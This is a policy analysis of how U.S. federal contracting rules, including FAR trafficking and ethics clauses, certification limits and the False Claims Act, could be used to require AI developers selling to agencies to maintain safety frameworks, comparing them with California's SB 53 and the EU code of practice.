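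The Defense Department can fund research and prototypes through agreements called other transactions (10 U.S.C. 4021 and 4022). They are not procurement contracts, so the FAR does not apply and its clauses are optional. Congress created the authority partly to attract companies that avoid ordinary government contracting. In June 2025 the department awarded OpenAI a prototype agreement of this kind worth up to $200 million, and in July it announced agreements with the same ceiling for Anthropic, Google and xAI. A successful prototype can lead to a production agreement outside the FAR without a new competition.

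GovWin's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the department announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to deploy AI on its classified networks. Whether a FAR clause could cover these deployments depends on the legal form of each agreement. If the agreements are other transactions, a safety framework requirement written only into the FAR would not cover some of the most sensitive uses of AI in government. The department could negotiate the same requirement into each agreement, or Congress could write a statute that covers both contracts and other transactions.

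**Resellers and cloud providers.** An agency can use a model without signing a contract with its developer. It can reach OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure cloud, or buy a subscription from a reseller. The cloud provider or reseller is then the prime contractor, and the developer has a duty only if the clause flows down to it. The clause may not flow down if the developer's share is below the threshold, or if the cloud provider uses a general supply agreement that covers all its customers. Section 1906 excludes some agreements from its definition of a subcontract. The U.S. Code's revision notes trace this exclusion to a 2017 amendment on supply agreements, which PolicyRisk describes as bulk commodity agreements that serve many contracts and are not tied to a single one. Access to a model may or may not count as a commodity, so a framework clause should name the model's developer, wherever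 that company is in the supply chain. GSA's draft AI clause took this approach by listing the developer among four roles.

According to PolicyRisk, Section 1906 does not allow agencies to waive laws when the prime contractor only resells commercial products or services without adding value. But a cloud provider that adds hosting, security and billing could argue that it adds value.

Agencies can experiment with AI models on USAi, a shared platform run by GSA. According to GovWin, 15 pilot agencies were using it when GSA prepared its fiscal 2027 budget. The site was free at first, but GSA planned to start charging agencies in fiscal 2027. An agency that uses a model this way may have no contract with any AI vendor, so the framework duty would have to be in GSA's agreement with the developer.

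### Four contracts under the existing tests

Four hypothetical purchases show how these rules combine. Assume that every vendor is a large business.

1. A developer licenses its chatbot to the whole government for a year at $1 per agency, under a new contract with no other sales.
2. The Defense Department signs a $200 million prototype agreement with a developer as an other transaction.
3. An agency pays a developer $20 million over two years to build a custom model for a task with no commercial equivalent. A subcontractor abroad labels training data for $1 million.
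4. A reseller provides three years of access to a model for $10 million and passes $3 million of it to the developer. All the work takes place in the United States.

| Purchase | Ethics code and duty to report crimes | Internal control system | Trafficking plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 government-wide license | No, below $7.5 million | No | No, below $700,000 |
| $200 million defense prototype | No, outside the FAR | No | No, outside the FAR |
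| $20 million custom development | Yes | Yes, because the work is not commercial | Yes, for the data labeling |
| $10 million sale through a reseller | Reseller only | No, commercial service | No, no work abroad |

Only the custom development contract would require the developer to run an internal control system, the closest existing equivalent of a safety framework. But because AI companies also adapt models for private customers, the developer could argue that the work is a commercial service. If the contracting officer agreed, the requirement would not apply. Under the reseller contract, the reseller would need an ethics code, but the developer's $3 million share is too small for the clause to flow down to it.

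The trafficking test works for the data labeling because forced labor and recruitment abuses depend on where people work and who hires them. It would make little sense for a safety framework, since a model trained and run entirely in the United States can still help someone build a weapon.

Lowering the dollar threshold would cover the reseller's developer but not the prototype agreement, and at $1 per agency the license could still fall below almost any threshold. An agency could instead value a license at its commercial price, but vendors negotiate large discounts and the two sides might disagree about that price. Contracting officers might also split purchases to stay below a threshold. One inspector general's office told the councils in 2008 that this had sometimes happened, and asked for no threshold at all. The councils replied that the statute had set one, but that the suspension and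 debarment rules applied to all contractors regardless of contract size.

Congress has written broader coverage before. Section 889 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2019, which restricts purchases of telecommunications equipment from Huawei and certain other Chinese companies, applies to contracts of any size, including those for commercial and COTS products. Congress was worried about the equipment itself, and a cheap router could be as risky as an expensive one. The same reasoning applies to an AI model sold for $1 per agency.

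### Triggers based on the model, the developer or the use

A framework rule could drop the contract tests and cover any agreement that gives an agency access to a certain kind of model. The drafter would then have to define that kind of model.

Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, is the most common basis for deciding coverage. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer can estimate the figure before training begins, and the price and legal form of a government purchase do not affect it. Capability also tends to rise with compute, at least among models built with similar methods.

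A fixed threshold for training compute will gradually miss models as capable as those it once covered, because better methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Developers can also give a smaller model some of a larger model's abilities, at much lower cost, by training it on the larger model's outputs. Existing laws use different thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. Contracting officers cannot measure training compute and would have to rely on a statement from the developer. A technical agency could instead publish a list of covered models and update it each year, which would also let it add dangerous models that fall below the threshold.

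**Developer revenue** is easier to check. SB 53 requires frameworks only from frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Companies of that size can afford safety staff, and they keep financial records that auditors can verify. But revenue is a poor measure of danger. Reflection, one of the eight companies in the Defense Department's May announcement, is a young developer of open-weight models and may well fall below $500 million. If it does, the military could run Reflection's models on classified networks without a framework, while a larger company would need one to sell a writing assistant. Revenue would be better used to decide how much documentation a developer must provide than whether it needs a framework.

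A trigger based on **intended use** would fit how agencies already manage their own AI. An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, M-25-21, requires agencies to take extra precautions with "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Contracting officers could apply this trigger more easily than one based on compute, because they know or can ask what the agency wants the model for. It would also exempt low-risk purchases and could cover even a small model that helps control a power grid or a weapon.

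Coverage is hard to decide mainly because agencies buy general-purpose models before they know all the ways they will use them. An office might buy a chatbot to summarize documents and later let it operate other software. Officials who want to buy quickly also have a reason to describe the use as routine. And many of the risks in a safety framework, such as someone outside the agency using the model to design a pathogen, have little to do with how the agency uses it.

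These weaknesses suggest using different triggers for different duties. Compute, or a published list of covered models, would determine which developers must have a framework, with no exemption for low prices, commercial sales or resale. Most large vendors already have a framework under state law, so the added cost would be modest. Intended use would determine which additional documents the agency needs, such as an account of risks specific to a classified network or a power grid. A drafter who kept a dollar threshold could apply it to those documents, because the cost of preparing them does depend on the contract.

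## Writing the minimum elements

After deciding which developers to cover, a drafter has to list what their frameworks must contain. The trafficking clause specifies the parts of a written plan in detail, including a hotline's telephone number. The ethics clause lists what the company must do, such as putting senior people in charge, training staff and reviewing its own practices, but not what the written code must contain. Both lists deal with misconduct that the law already defines. Neither covers how to measure a product's danger, so a drafter can take only part of an AI framework from them.

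### The five parts of a trafficking plan

Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a trafficking plan must include at least:

1. An awareness program that informs employees of the government's policy, the prohibited activities and the penalties for violations.
2. A process for reporting violations without fear of retaliation, including a way to give every employee the phone number and email address of the Global Human Trafficking Hotline.
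3. A recruitment and wage plan that permits only recruitment companies with trained employees, bans recruitment fees, and ensures that wages meet the host country's legal requirements or explains any difference.
4. A housing plan, if the contractor or a subcontractor intends to provide or arrange housing, that ensures the housing meets host-country standards.
5. Procedures to prevent trafficking by agents and subcontractors "at any tier and at any dollar value", and to monitor, detect and terminate those involved in it.

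The fifth part covers many companies too small to need a plan of their own, such as a local recruiter who earns $5,000. An AI equivalent would require a vendor to write procedures for the data-labeling firms, cloud hosts and outside testers that handle its models, however small their contracts.

The plan requirement can ban recruitment fees in a few words because the clause defines the term elsewhere, in 13 categories. These include charges for visas, medical examinations, airfare, security deposits and equipment. A payment counts as a fee whether the worker pays in cash, through wage deductions or with free labor, and whether the employer or a labor broker collects it. Without this definition, a recruiter could avoid the ban by renaming the fee.

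Words such as "deploy" need the same care in a rule about AI. California's SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, so a developer that runs a model only inside the company has not deployed it, and the law has to cover internal use separately. A federal clause requiring safety tests "before deployment" would miss internal use unless it also covered that use separately.

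The clause requires the contractor to post the plan and supply it on request. If posting is impracticable, the contractor must instead give each worker the relevant contents in writing.

The list does not require the contractor to name a responsible official, write down its risks or revise the plan. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, addressed some of these gaps in a 2019 memorandum of best practices. According to the law blog Inside Government Contracts, OMB acknowledged that the regulation did not require an accountability official, but called appointing one an important step. OMB also advised contractors to update their policies regularly and audit their subcontractors. Contracting officers may use these practices to assess a contractor's program, but a contractor can still satisfy the list without making anyone responsible for carrying out the plan.

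### Fitting the plan to the contract

A trafficking plan must be "appropriate" for the contract, considering how large and complex the job is and what the work involves. For the work, the Federal Acquisition Regulation names two factors: how many non-US citizens the contractor expects to employ, and the risk that the contract will involve services or supplies susceptible to trafficking. A firm that sends six American engineers abroad to maintain a radar could write a short plan. A firm that hires 2,000 migrant cooks and cleaners for a military base would need detailed controls on its recruiters. Scaling changes only the depth of the plan, because every element is required of both firms apart from the housing plan, which is conditional.

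This wording spares small contractors pointless paperwork, but it gives reviewers few standards for judging a plan. The contractor first decides what is appropriate, and an official who finds the plan too thin has to rely on their own judgment to challenge it. The named factors help a little, because the official can ask how many foreign workers the firm will hire and whether the plan reflects that number.

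An AI clause should also name its factors, but contract size would be as poor a guide here as it is for coverage. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) uses a better basis, the risks from the model. It scales the depth of a developer's assessment and documentation to those risks, and lets smaller companies report in less detail.

An anti-trafficking plan has to fit the contract, so contractors asked whether they needed a separate plan for each contract. According to Inside Government Contracts, OMB answered that multiple plans might be impractical and encouraged a single company-wide plan that the contractor tailors to specific contracts. This approach suits AI even better, because a developer sells much the same model to every customer, while labor law and recruiting practices differ from country to country. An AI vendor could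 give every agency the same framework and add an annex on the risks of a particular use.

One framework can also serve several regulators. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, based its *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025) primarily on the EU code and secondarily on other sources, including SB 53. The weak point of a company-wide document is that a busy vendor may never tailor it. A clause can address this by making the annex a separate item with its own deadline.

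### The ethics system and the Sentencing Guidelines

The ethics list comes from rules for sentencing convicted companies. The U.S. Sentencing Commission writes guidelines for federal judges, and its chapter on organizations took effect on November 1, 1991 (Jackson and Grilli, *The History of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*). Under these guidelines, a company's earlier efforts to prevent and detect crime affect its penalty. The Commission (2022) described this as a "carrot and stick" philosophy meant to get companies to police themselves.

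The criteria for an effective compliance program at first appeared only in the commentary. The U.S. Sentencing Commission (2004) moved the criteria into their own guideline, section 8B2.1, and explained the amendment as a way to emphasize such programs. The amendment also gave boards and executives more responsibility and added a duty to promote a culture of ethical conduct and compliance with the law. The FAR clause repeats that duty almost word for word.

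The training that the clause requires must reach the company's principals (its officers, directors, owners and senior managers) as well as its employees. The internal control system must provide for:

1. Responsibility "at a sufficiently high level" and adequate resources.
2. Reasonable efforts not to have as a principal anyone whom due diligence would have exposed as having acted against the company's code.
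3. Periodic reviews of the company's practices and controls, including audits to detect crime, evaluations of whether the program works, and assessments of the risk of crime, followed by changes to reduce that risk.
4. An internal reporting channel, such as a hotline, that allows anonymity or confidentiality, with instructions encouraging employees to use it.
5. Discipline for improper conduct and for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent or detect it.
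6. Timely written disclosure to the government of certain crimes and False Claims Act violations.
7. Full cooperation with government audits, investigations and corrective actions.

The FAR councils explained in the Federal Register that they chose not to copy the guidelines verbatim because a contractor setting up a control system is in a different situation from a company accused of a crime. They went further than the guidelines on disclosure by making self-reporting compulsory. The commentary to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025) lists self-reporting as one of the steps that a reasonable response to a crime "may include".

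The councils also left out parts of the guidelines. The guidelines require a company's board to understand and oversee the compliance program, and require the people who run it day to day to have direct access to the board. The FAR list has neither requirement. It also lacks the guidelines' incentives for employees who follow the program. One respondent asked the councils to add incentives, and they replied that companies should decide for themselves. The hotline requirement also omits the guidelines' phrase "without fear of retaliation", although a separate statute protects contractors' whistleblowers.

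For AI, the most serious of these omissions is the board. Executives decide whether to release a model, often under commercial pressure, and a safety officer who reports only to those executives has nobody else to appeal to. A drafter should take this element from the guidelines instead of the FAR.

Much of the list depends on words such as "reasonable", "adequate" and "periodic". A judge can apply them after a conviction because the facts of the crime show where the program worked or failed, but a contracting officer reviewing the same program at the start of a contract has no incident to test it against.

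Respondents noticed the vagueness in 2008. One asked whether screening a principal meant a simple questionnaire or costly interviews with friends and neighbors. The councils called this a business decision for the contractor. Another asked what monitoring would be enough, and the councils said standard business practice consistent with generally accepted accounting principles should be sufficient. That answer worked because accountants had already agreed on those principles. AI developers have no equally settled method for testing whether a model could help someone make a weapon, so the same answer would let each vendor set its own standard.

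### What a reviewer can check from paper

The elements of both lists fall into three kinds. A document requirement is met when a text with the right contents exists. A process requirement is met when the company keeps doing something, such as training its staff. A result requirement is met when conditions are as they should be, for example when workers' housing is safe. Some elements combine two kinds.

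| List | Element | Kind | What paper can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trafficking | Awareness program | Process | Topics covered, attendance records |
| Trafficking | Reporting without retaliation | Process and result | Hotline details, but not whether workers feel safe using them |
| Trafficking | Recruitment and wage plan | Document and result | The ban on fees, but not what workers paid |
| Trafficking | Housing plan | Document and result | The promised standard, but not the state of the rooms |
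| Trafficking | Procedures for agents and subcontractors | Process | Written procedures, records of audits and terminations |
| Trafficking | Posting and supply on request | Document | The plan itself and any public web copy |
| Ethics | Written code | Document | The full text |
| Ethics | Training | Process | Course materials, attendance records |
| Ethics | Responsibility and resources | Process | Job titles and budgets, but not real authority |
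| Ethics | Screening of principals | Process | Records of background checks |
| Ethics | Periodic review and risk assessment | Process | Review reports and later changes |
| Ethics | Reporting channel | Process | Instructions to staff, number of reports |
| Ethics | Discipline | Process | Case files, if any cases have arisen |
| Ethics | Disclosure | Process | Disclosures made, but not violations kept quiet |
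| Ethics | Cooperation | Process | Little until an investigation begins |

Most of the elements are processes, and a reviewer can learn from the plan only that the company describes them. The reviewer needs records to find out whether a process is followed, and usually a visit or interviews with workers to check a result. Neither list requires the contractor to send such records to the agency routinely. An AI clause could make processes much easier to check by requiring a few facts with dates, such as when the developer last reviewed its framework and how many internal reports it received.

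Only the trafficking plan requires measurable results, and it relies on standards set elsewhere. The host country's law already sets the standards for wages and housing, so the FAR Council did not have to. A drafter of an AI rule has few such standards to borrow. The rule could require the vendor's model to be "safe", but a reviewer would have no standard to judge the model by.

Neither list sets a tolerable level of risk. Forced labor and bribery are illegal in any amount, so a contractor never has to state how much of either it will accept. An AI developer, however, cannot promise that a capable model will never contribute to an attack. Releasing the model means accepting some risk, and the developer should state in its framework how much risk it accepts and how it measured that risk.

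The ethics clause and the guidelines also don't require outside testing. The clause requires "monitoring and auditing to detect criminal conduct", but the company's own staff can do both. The guidelines mention an outside adviser only as an option after a crime. Investigators can at least examine a contractor's accounts and personnel files later. An AI developer may hold the only evidence of what its model could do before release, so the lack of an outside check is a more serious problem for AI.

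### The FAR lists beside the AI framework rules

SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe how it approaches ten topics:

- use of recognized standards and best practices
- thresholds for dangerous capabilities
- mitigations
- review before deployment or extensive internal use
- third-party assessment
- updates to the framework
- security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves)
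- response to critical safety incidents
- internal governance
- risks from the developer's own use of its models

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's legislative analysis, *SB 53* (2025), called this "a very light-touch approach". The ten topics specify what the document must cover, but developers must also comply with their own frameworks, so any process they describe becomes binding. The drawback is that specific promises are easier to break than vague ones.

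The EU code is more demanding. It is voluntary, but the European Commission accepts it as a way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, and xAI as a signatory to the safety chapter only. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, suggested the safety chapter may indicate the norms that will shape expectations worldwide.

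The table compares what each set of rules requires, including a few duties outside the plan or framework itself, such as SB 53's reporting channel.

| Topic | Ethics clause | Trafficking clause | SB 53 | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Responsibility at a high level | None | Developer describes its practices | Oversight, management, monitoring and assurance roles |
| Resources | "Adequate" | None | None | Staff, money, information and computing power |
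| Internal reporting | Anonymous or confidential | Without fear of retaliation | Anonymous, for staff who handle safety risks | An example of a healthy risk culture |
| Review | Periodic | Annual certification only | At least yearly | At least yearly |
| Staff training | Yes | Awareness program | None | On insider threats |
| Discipline | Yes | Yes | None | None |
| Suppliers | Clause in larger subcontracts | Prevent, monitor and terminate | None | Background checks for some contractors |
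| Capability thresholds | None | None | Developer sets its own | Developer sets its own, which must be measurable |
| Model evaluations | None | None | Developer describes its approach | Required, at least state of the art |
| Outside testing | None | None | Developer describes its approach | Required, with exceptions |
| Security of model weights | None | None | Developer describes its practices | Listed measures or equivalents |
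| Deployment decisions | None | None | Developer describes its review | Proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable |

The overlap is in the first few rows, and even there the AI rules are often more precise. The ethics clause would let a company put its head of sales in charge of compliance if the post was senior enough. The European Commission's code presumes that a developer has met its governance duty if, among other things, an executive with no responsibility for research or products monitors the risks. The code also requires a yearly assessment of whether the framework is adequate and whether the developer followed it, including the reasons for any lapse, while the FAR sets no interval for its "periodic" review.

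SB 53 requires a reporting channel with monthly updates to the person who made the report and quarterly updates to officers and directors, except those accused in the report. But the channel covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed something alarming would have no right to use it. The FAR hotline is open to employees generally, and an AI clause should require the same.

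The last five rows have no FAR counterpart, so a drafter would have to take them from AI rules. The EU code requires developers to define risk tiers by what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. They must describe the protections needed at each tier and estimate when their models will pass the highest tier reached so far. Before release, they assess the risk with a safety margin and go ahead only if they judge it acceptable. The code lists four risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

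The EU code does not fix a tolerable level of risk either, because the developer still decides where the tiers lie and what is acceptable. But the code does require a written justification, and developers must give regulators the unredacted framework within five business days of its approval. They must also use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or they searched early and found nobody qualified. SB 53 requires only a description of how the developer approaches third-party assessment, so a sentence promising to consult outside experts "where appropriate" might be enough.

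The FAR lists cover some ordinary management duties that the AI rules omit. SB 53 does not require developers to train staff on the framework, discipline people who ignore it or control the risks that suppliers create. It requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but not breaches of their own frameworks. The EU code covers resources well but has no duty to discipline staff. It lists suitable incentives for safety staff as a sign of a healthy risk culture, and the FAR councils declined to require that kind of measure in 2008.

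SB 53 does not apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a federal contract. A federal clause with its own framework requirements could therefore displace parts of the state law by accident. To prevent this, the drafter can state that the federal elements are in addition to any framework state law requires.

### A detailed list or a short one

In 2008, one respondent complained to the FAR councils about having to satisfy "a laundry list of mandates", while another worried that companies would treat the minimum requirements as the maximum. The Justice Department's criminal division wanted ethics training to cover the False Claims Act. The councils refused because contractors might put "undue emphasis" on any subjects the regulation named.

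That concern applies strongly to AI. If a clause named three biological weapons tests, vendors would have reason to prepare for those tests and neglect a danger that nobody had foreseen when the clause was written. The tests could also become useless before the FAR Council replaced them. A developer with better methods would still have to run the listed tests.

The councils nevertheless chose to list the elements of the control system in the clause. Several respondents wanted the clause simply to refer to section 8B2.1 of the guidelines "as amended from time to time", but the councils answered that a list lets contractors know what to expect. The U.S. Sentencing Commission has amended section 8B2.1 five times since the 2008 rule, and none of those changes carried over automatically to the FAR list. An AI clause that incorporated SB 53 or the EU code by reference would stay current, but it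 would let California or the European Commission change the terms of federal contracts.

Detailed requirements also make plans easier to check, though they don't guarantee that the plans are good. Few contracting officers can judge whether a developer's evaluations are sound, but any of them can see whether a framework names a responsible executive or states a threshold. GAO could identify incomplete trafficking plans only because the clause listed the required contents. If the rule had required just an "adequate" plan, the auditors would have had to argue with each contractor over whether its plan qualified.

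The EU code's security appendix is a workable compromise. It pairs each objective with a specific measure. For example, to prevent unauthorized access to stored model weights, a developer should encrypt them with at least 256-bit security. To prevent unnecessary access, it should check at least every six months who and what can access them. A developer may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but must justify the change in its report to regulators. A reviewer without technical training can check that each listed measure is present or its replacement is justified, so an expert needs to examine only the exceptions.

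The guidelines also keep a short list up to date by counting a company's failure to follow applicable industry practice against it when a judge decides whether its program was effective. The standard therefore rises as companies improve. For AI, this would work only if the leading developers kept improving. If competitive pressure led them all to weaken their practices, the standard would fall too.

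The clause itself should probably spell out the elements that a non-expert can check. These include the responsible executive and that person's access to the board, the measurable thresholds, what the developer will do when a model crosses one, who tested the model, and the date of the last review. Test methods and security measures belong in a technical annex that an expert agency can update without a new FAR rule.

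## Requiring a certification

A vendor's framework can contain every required element and still describe procedures that nobody at the company follows. To address this, a drafter can require a certification, which is a signed statement that some fact about the framework is true. The trafficking rule requires one, but the ethics clause does not. Contractors have vouched for their own written plans on a much larger scale in defense cybersecurity. The Justice Department has recovered money from companies that vouched for their plans falsely, and the Pentagon has been trying since 2020 to replace self-assessment with outside inspection.

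### What a contractor signs about trafficking

The Federal Acquisition Regulation requires the pre-award certification only from the "apparent successful Offeror", the company the agency is about to choose. If a subcontractor has enough work abroad to need a plan, the prime contractor must require it to certify as well, before award and every year afterwards.

Each certification contains two statements. In one, the company states that it has implemented a compliance plan to prevent the prohibited activities, to monitor for and detect them, and to terminate subcontractors that engage in them. It makes the other "after having conducted due diligence", and chooses between two versions:

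- To the best of its knowledge and belief, neither the company nor any of its agents, subcontractors or their agents is engaged in the prohibited activities.
- Abuses have come to light, and the company or its subcontractor has taken "the appropriate remedial and referral actions".

The words "knowledge and belief" protect a company that looked for abuses and honestly missed one. They do not qualify the statement that the company has implemented a compliance plan. If it has not, that statement is false, whatever its managers believed.

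The clause does not define due diligence. A contractor with 40 foreign suppliers might interview workers at each one, or it might email each a questionnaire and file the replies. The certification is clearly false only if the company made no inquiry, and in that case it is false even if none of the suppliers did anything wrong.

Without the version of the certification for known abuses, a contractor that found and fixed a problem would have to lie or lose the award. The contractor need not describe the abuse in the certification, but a separate part of the clause requires it to tell the contracting officer and the inspector general immediately about credible allegations and any action it has taken. An AI certification needs a similar alternative, because a developer that tests its safeguards seriously will sometimes find that they failed.

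Neither text names the official who must sign, so a trafficking certification can come from a contracts manager with no direct knowledge of how workers were recruited. By contrast, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires a public company's chief executive and chief financial officer to personally certify its financial reports.

The timing of the first certification is also awkward. The company must state that it "has implemented" a plan before it has the contract, and often before it has hired the recruiters or rented the housing that the plan governs. At that stage, this can mean little more than that the plan exists and somebody is ready to run it. The certification a year later should mean more, but the contractor still never certifies that it followed the plan throughout the year. Whether it did so is considered only after a violation, when the Federal Acquisition Regulation lets the contracting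 officer be more lenient with a contractor that "was in compliance with the plan" and has taken remedial action.

According to a 2024 Federal Register notice, the government uses the certification to obtain "reasonable assurance" that contractors and subcontractors know the rules and are complying with them. That is a lot to infer from two sentences submitted without the plan or any account of the inquiry. Auditors have also found contracts for which the government did not receive the certification.

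The government does not require contractors to certify their ethics systems, which spares it from collecting and filing thousands of forms. But an annual certification would force someone at the company to find out whether the hotline works. Without one, if the system turns out not to exist, investigators can show that the company broke its contract but have no signed false statement.

### The limit on new certifications

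A drafter cannot simply add a certification to the FAR. In 1996 Congress ordered the Administrator for Federal Procurement Policy to propose removing every certification that no statute specifically imposed. The administrator could keep such a certification only if the FAR Council justified it in writing and determined that there was "no less burdensome means" of administering and enforcing the underlying rule.

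Section 1304 of Title 41 of the U.S. Code, *Contract clauses and certifications*, limits new certification requirements. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) can include one only if a statute specifically imposes it, or if the FAR Council justifies it in writing and the administrator approves it in writing. The FAR repeats this rule in *1.107 Certifications*. For an agency's own procurement regulation, the agency's senior procurement executive writes the justification and the head of the agency approves it. A law cannot be read to require a certification unless it expressly does so.

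The trafficking certification meets the test because Title XVII requires it. An AI statute that ordered vendors to "maintain and follow" a framework, without mentioning certification, would not meet it, so the FAR Council would have to persuade the administrator to approve a certification requirement.

An executive order is not a statute, so a president who wanted to require a certification would need the administrator's written approval. That should be easy to get, since the administrator works in the White House budget office. GSA could add a certification requirement to its AI clause if the head of GSA approved. A bill can avoid the need for approval with one sentence saying that the vendor "shall certify" the stated facts.

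The 1996 test is also a good way to decide what an AI vendor should certify. Large developers already publish their frameworks, so certifying that one exists would add paperwork and almost no information. But an agency usually cannot see from outside whether the developer ran the tests it promised before releasing a model, and a certification is one of the few easy ways to get a statement about it.

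A certification is more useful when the government can check it against records. Since a 2008 amendment, the FAR has required bidders to certify whether they are delinquent on their federal taxes. In a January 2010 memorandum reproduced in the U.S. Code, President Obama directed the tax commissioner to review the accuracy of those certifications. GAO counted tens of thousands of contractors with serious tax delinquencies, who owed an estimated $5 billion or more. The tax agency could check each certification against its own records. No federal agency holds comparable records of what an AI developer did before a release, so an AI rule would have to require the developer to keep them.

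### How a false certification becomes a false claim

A false certification alone does not violate the False Claims Act. The act protects federal money, so the government, or a whistleblower suing on its behalf, has to connect the falsehood to a request for payment. For example, a caterer with a $10 million contract at a military base abroad might certify that it has implemented a trafficking plan and send an invoice every month, even though the plan is a downloaded template and nobody has spoken to the recruiters about fees.

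The plaintiff has to show that something was false, which is easy here because the caterer stated in writing that it had implemented a plan. If it had signed nothing, the plaintiff would have to argue that the invoices were misleading. The Supreme Court accepted an argument of this kind in *Universal Health Services v. United States ex rel. Escobar* (2016). A teenager had died after treatment at a Massachusetts mental health clinic where many of the staff were unlicensed and unsupervised. The clinic had billed Medicaid using codes for particular services and kinds of staff. The court held that a bill can be false if it makes specific representations about a service that are half-truths because they leave out a violation.

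An invoice for "catering, March" contains very little about recruiters, so a plaintiff might struggle to argue that it is a half-truth. A contractor with a fictitious ethics system could raise the same defense. With a signed trafficking certification, the plaintiff doesn't need to make this argument. Because the certification comes before award, the plaintiff can also argue that it helped the caterer win the contract and so tainted every later invoice.

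The plaintiff must also prove knowledge. The act covers people who know a statement is false, deliberately avoid finding out, or recklessly disregard the truth, and the plaintiff need not prove an intent to defraud. An executive who signed without asking anyone about the recruiters would be at risk. In 2023 the Supreme Court held in *SuperValu* that knowledge depends on what the defendant actually believed when it made the claim. So even when a duty is loosely worded, a company that privately thought its plan inadequate cannot rely on a lawyer's later argument that "appropriate" could have meant almost anything.

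Materiality is usually the hardest part. A falsehood is material if it has a natural tendency to influence payment, or is capable of doing so. In *Escobar* the court called this standard "demanding". A requirement is not material merely because the government labels it a condition of payment or could have refused to pay. If officials pay a claim in full despite actually knowing about the violation, that is very strong evidence that the requirement was not material.

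The caterer's lawyers would argue that officials do not have to request the plan. If an agency had kept paying contractors whose certifications it knew were missing, they would also argue that the agency cared little about the certifications. The government would answer that Congress specifically required the certification, that the clause lists suspension of payments as a remedy, and that trafficking is not a minor or technical matter. A court could reasonably rule either way if the plan was defective but no trafficking was proven.

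An agency can make materiality easier to prove by addressing it in the contract. Executive Order 14173, the January 2025 order that ended contractors' affirmative action programs, required agencies to have contractors agree that compliance with anti-discrimination law is material to payment. An AI clause could include the same term for compliance with the vendor's framework. Under *Escobar*, the term would help show materiality but would not settle the question. The agency will have much better evidence if it withholds payment or restricts use when vendors break their commitments.

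Another problem for AI is that damages depend on the government's loss. A defendant owes three times that loss, plus a penalty for each false claim that currently tops out at roughly $28,000. If a developer sells its model to an agency for $1 a year, three times the loss is at most $3. The penalty would be much larger than the price but trivial to a company with billions in revenue. The act therefore does little about promotional licenses, but it is a serious deterrent for a $200 million agreement, including one outside the FAR, since it applies to claims for federal money generally.

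### Defense contractors that scored themselves

Since the end of 2017, defense contractors that handle certain sensitive information have had to meet the 110 security requirements in Special Publication 800-171 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The requirements cover matters such as passwords, access and incident response. The contractor must also keep a written system security plan that describes each information system, its boundaries, its connections to other systems and how it meets each requirement. The plan resembles an AI safety framework in that the company writes it about its own technology, which officials rarely see.

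At first contractors only promised to comply. In 2019 the Defense Department's inspector general found that contractors were not consistently meeting the requirements. Since November 30, 2020, they have had to post a score in a department database. Each requirement is worth one, three or five points depending on how much damage its absence could do. A company starts at 110 and subtracts the points for everything it has not implemented. The deductions add up to 313, so a company that has implemented nothing scores −203.

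MORSECORP, an Army and Air Force contractor in Cambridge, Massachusetts, posted a score of 104 out of 110 on January 21, 2021. In the Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2025), the company admitted that for the three years up to that date it had no consolidated written security plan for each of its systems. From 2018 to 2022 it had also used an outside email host without making sure that the host met the Defense Department's security standards.

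In May 2022 MORSECORP hired a consultant to look for gaps. On July 27 the consultant reported a score of −142, 246 points lower than the 104 in the database. The company had fully implemented about 22% of the requirements, and the consultant proposed 72 plans to fix the rest. MORSECORP left the 104 in place. Its head of security, Kevin Berich, sued in January 2023. Foley & Lardner's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration* identifies him as the whistleblower. The government served a subpoena in March 2023. The company posted a new score, 57, that June and reached 110 in May 2024.

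MORSECORP agreed to pay $4.6 million, including $2.3 million in restitution. Berich's share was $851,000, according to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*.

The evidence of falsity and knowledge was unusually strong. Because the requirements are specific and the scoring method is fixed, a second assessor could calculate a score to compare with the company's own. The consultant's report showed what the company knew from July 2022 onward. The report is weaker evidence about January 2021 because it describes the systems 18 months later, though MORSECORP admitted that it had not met every requirement throughout the period. The parties settled, so no court ruled on materiality.

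Arnold & Porter's *DOJ's Civil-Cyber Fraud Initiative Strikes Again* (2025) counts this as the ninth settlement under the cyber-fraud initiative that the Justice Department announced in 2021, and the third to focus on these NIST requirements. The two largest at that point were $11 million each. Later in 2025, Georgia Tech's research corporation paid $875,000, without admitting liability, to settle allegations that included reporting a score of 98 for a campus-wide system that did not exist.

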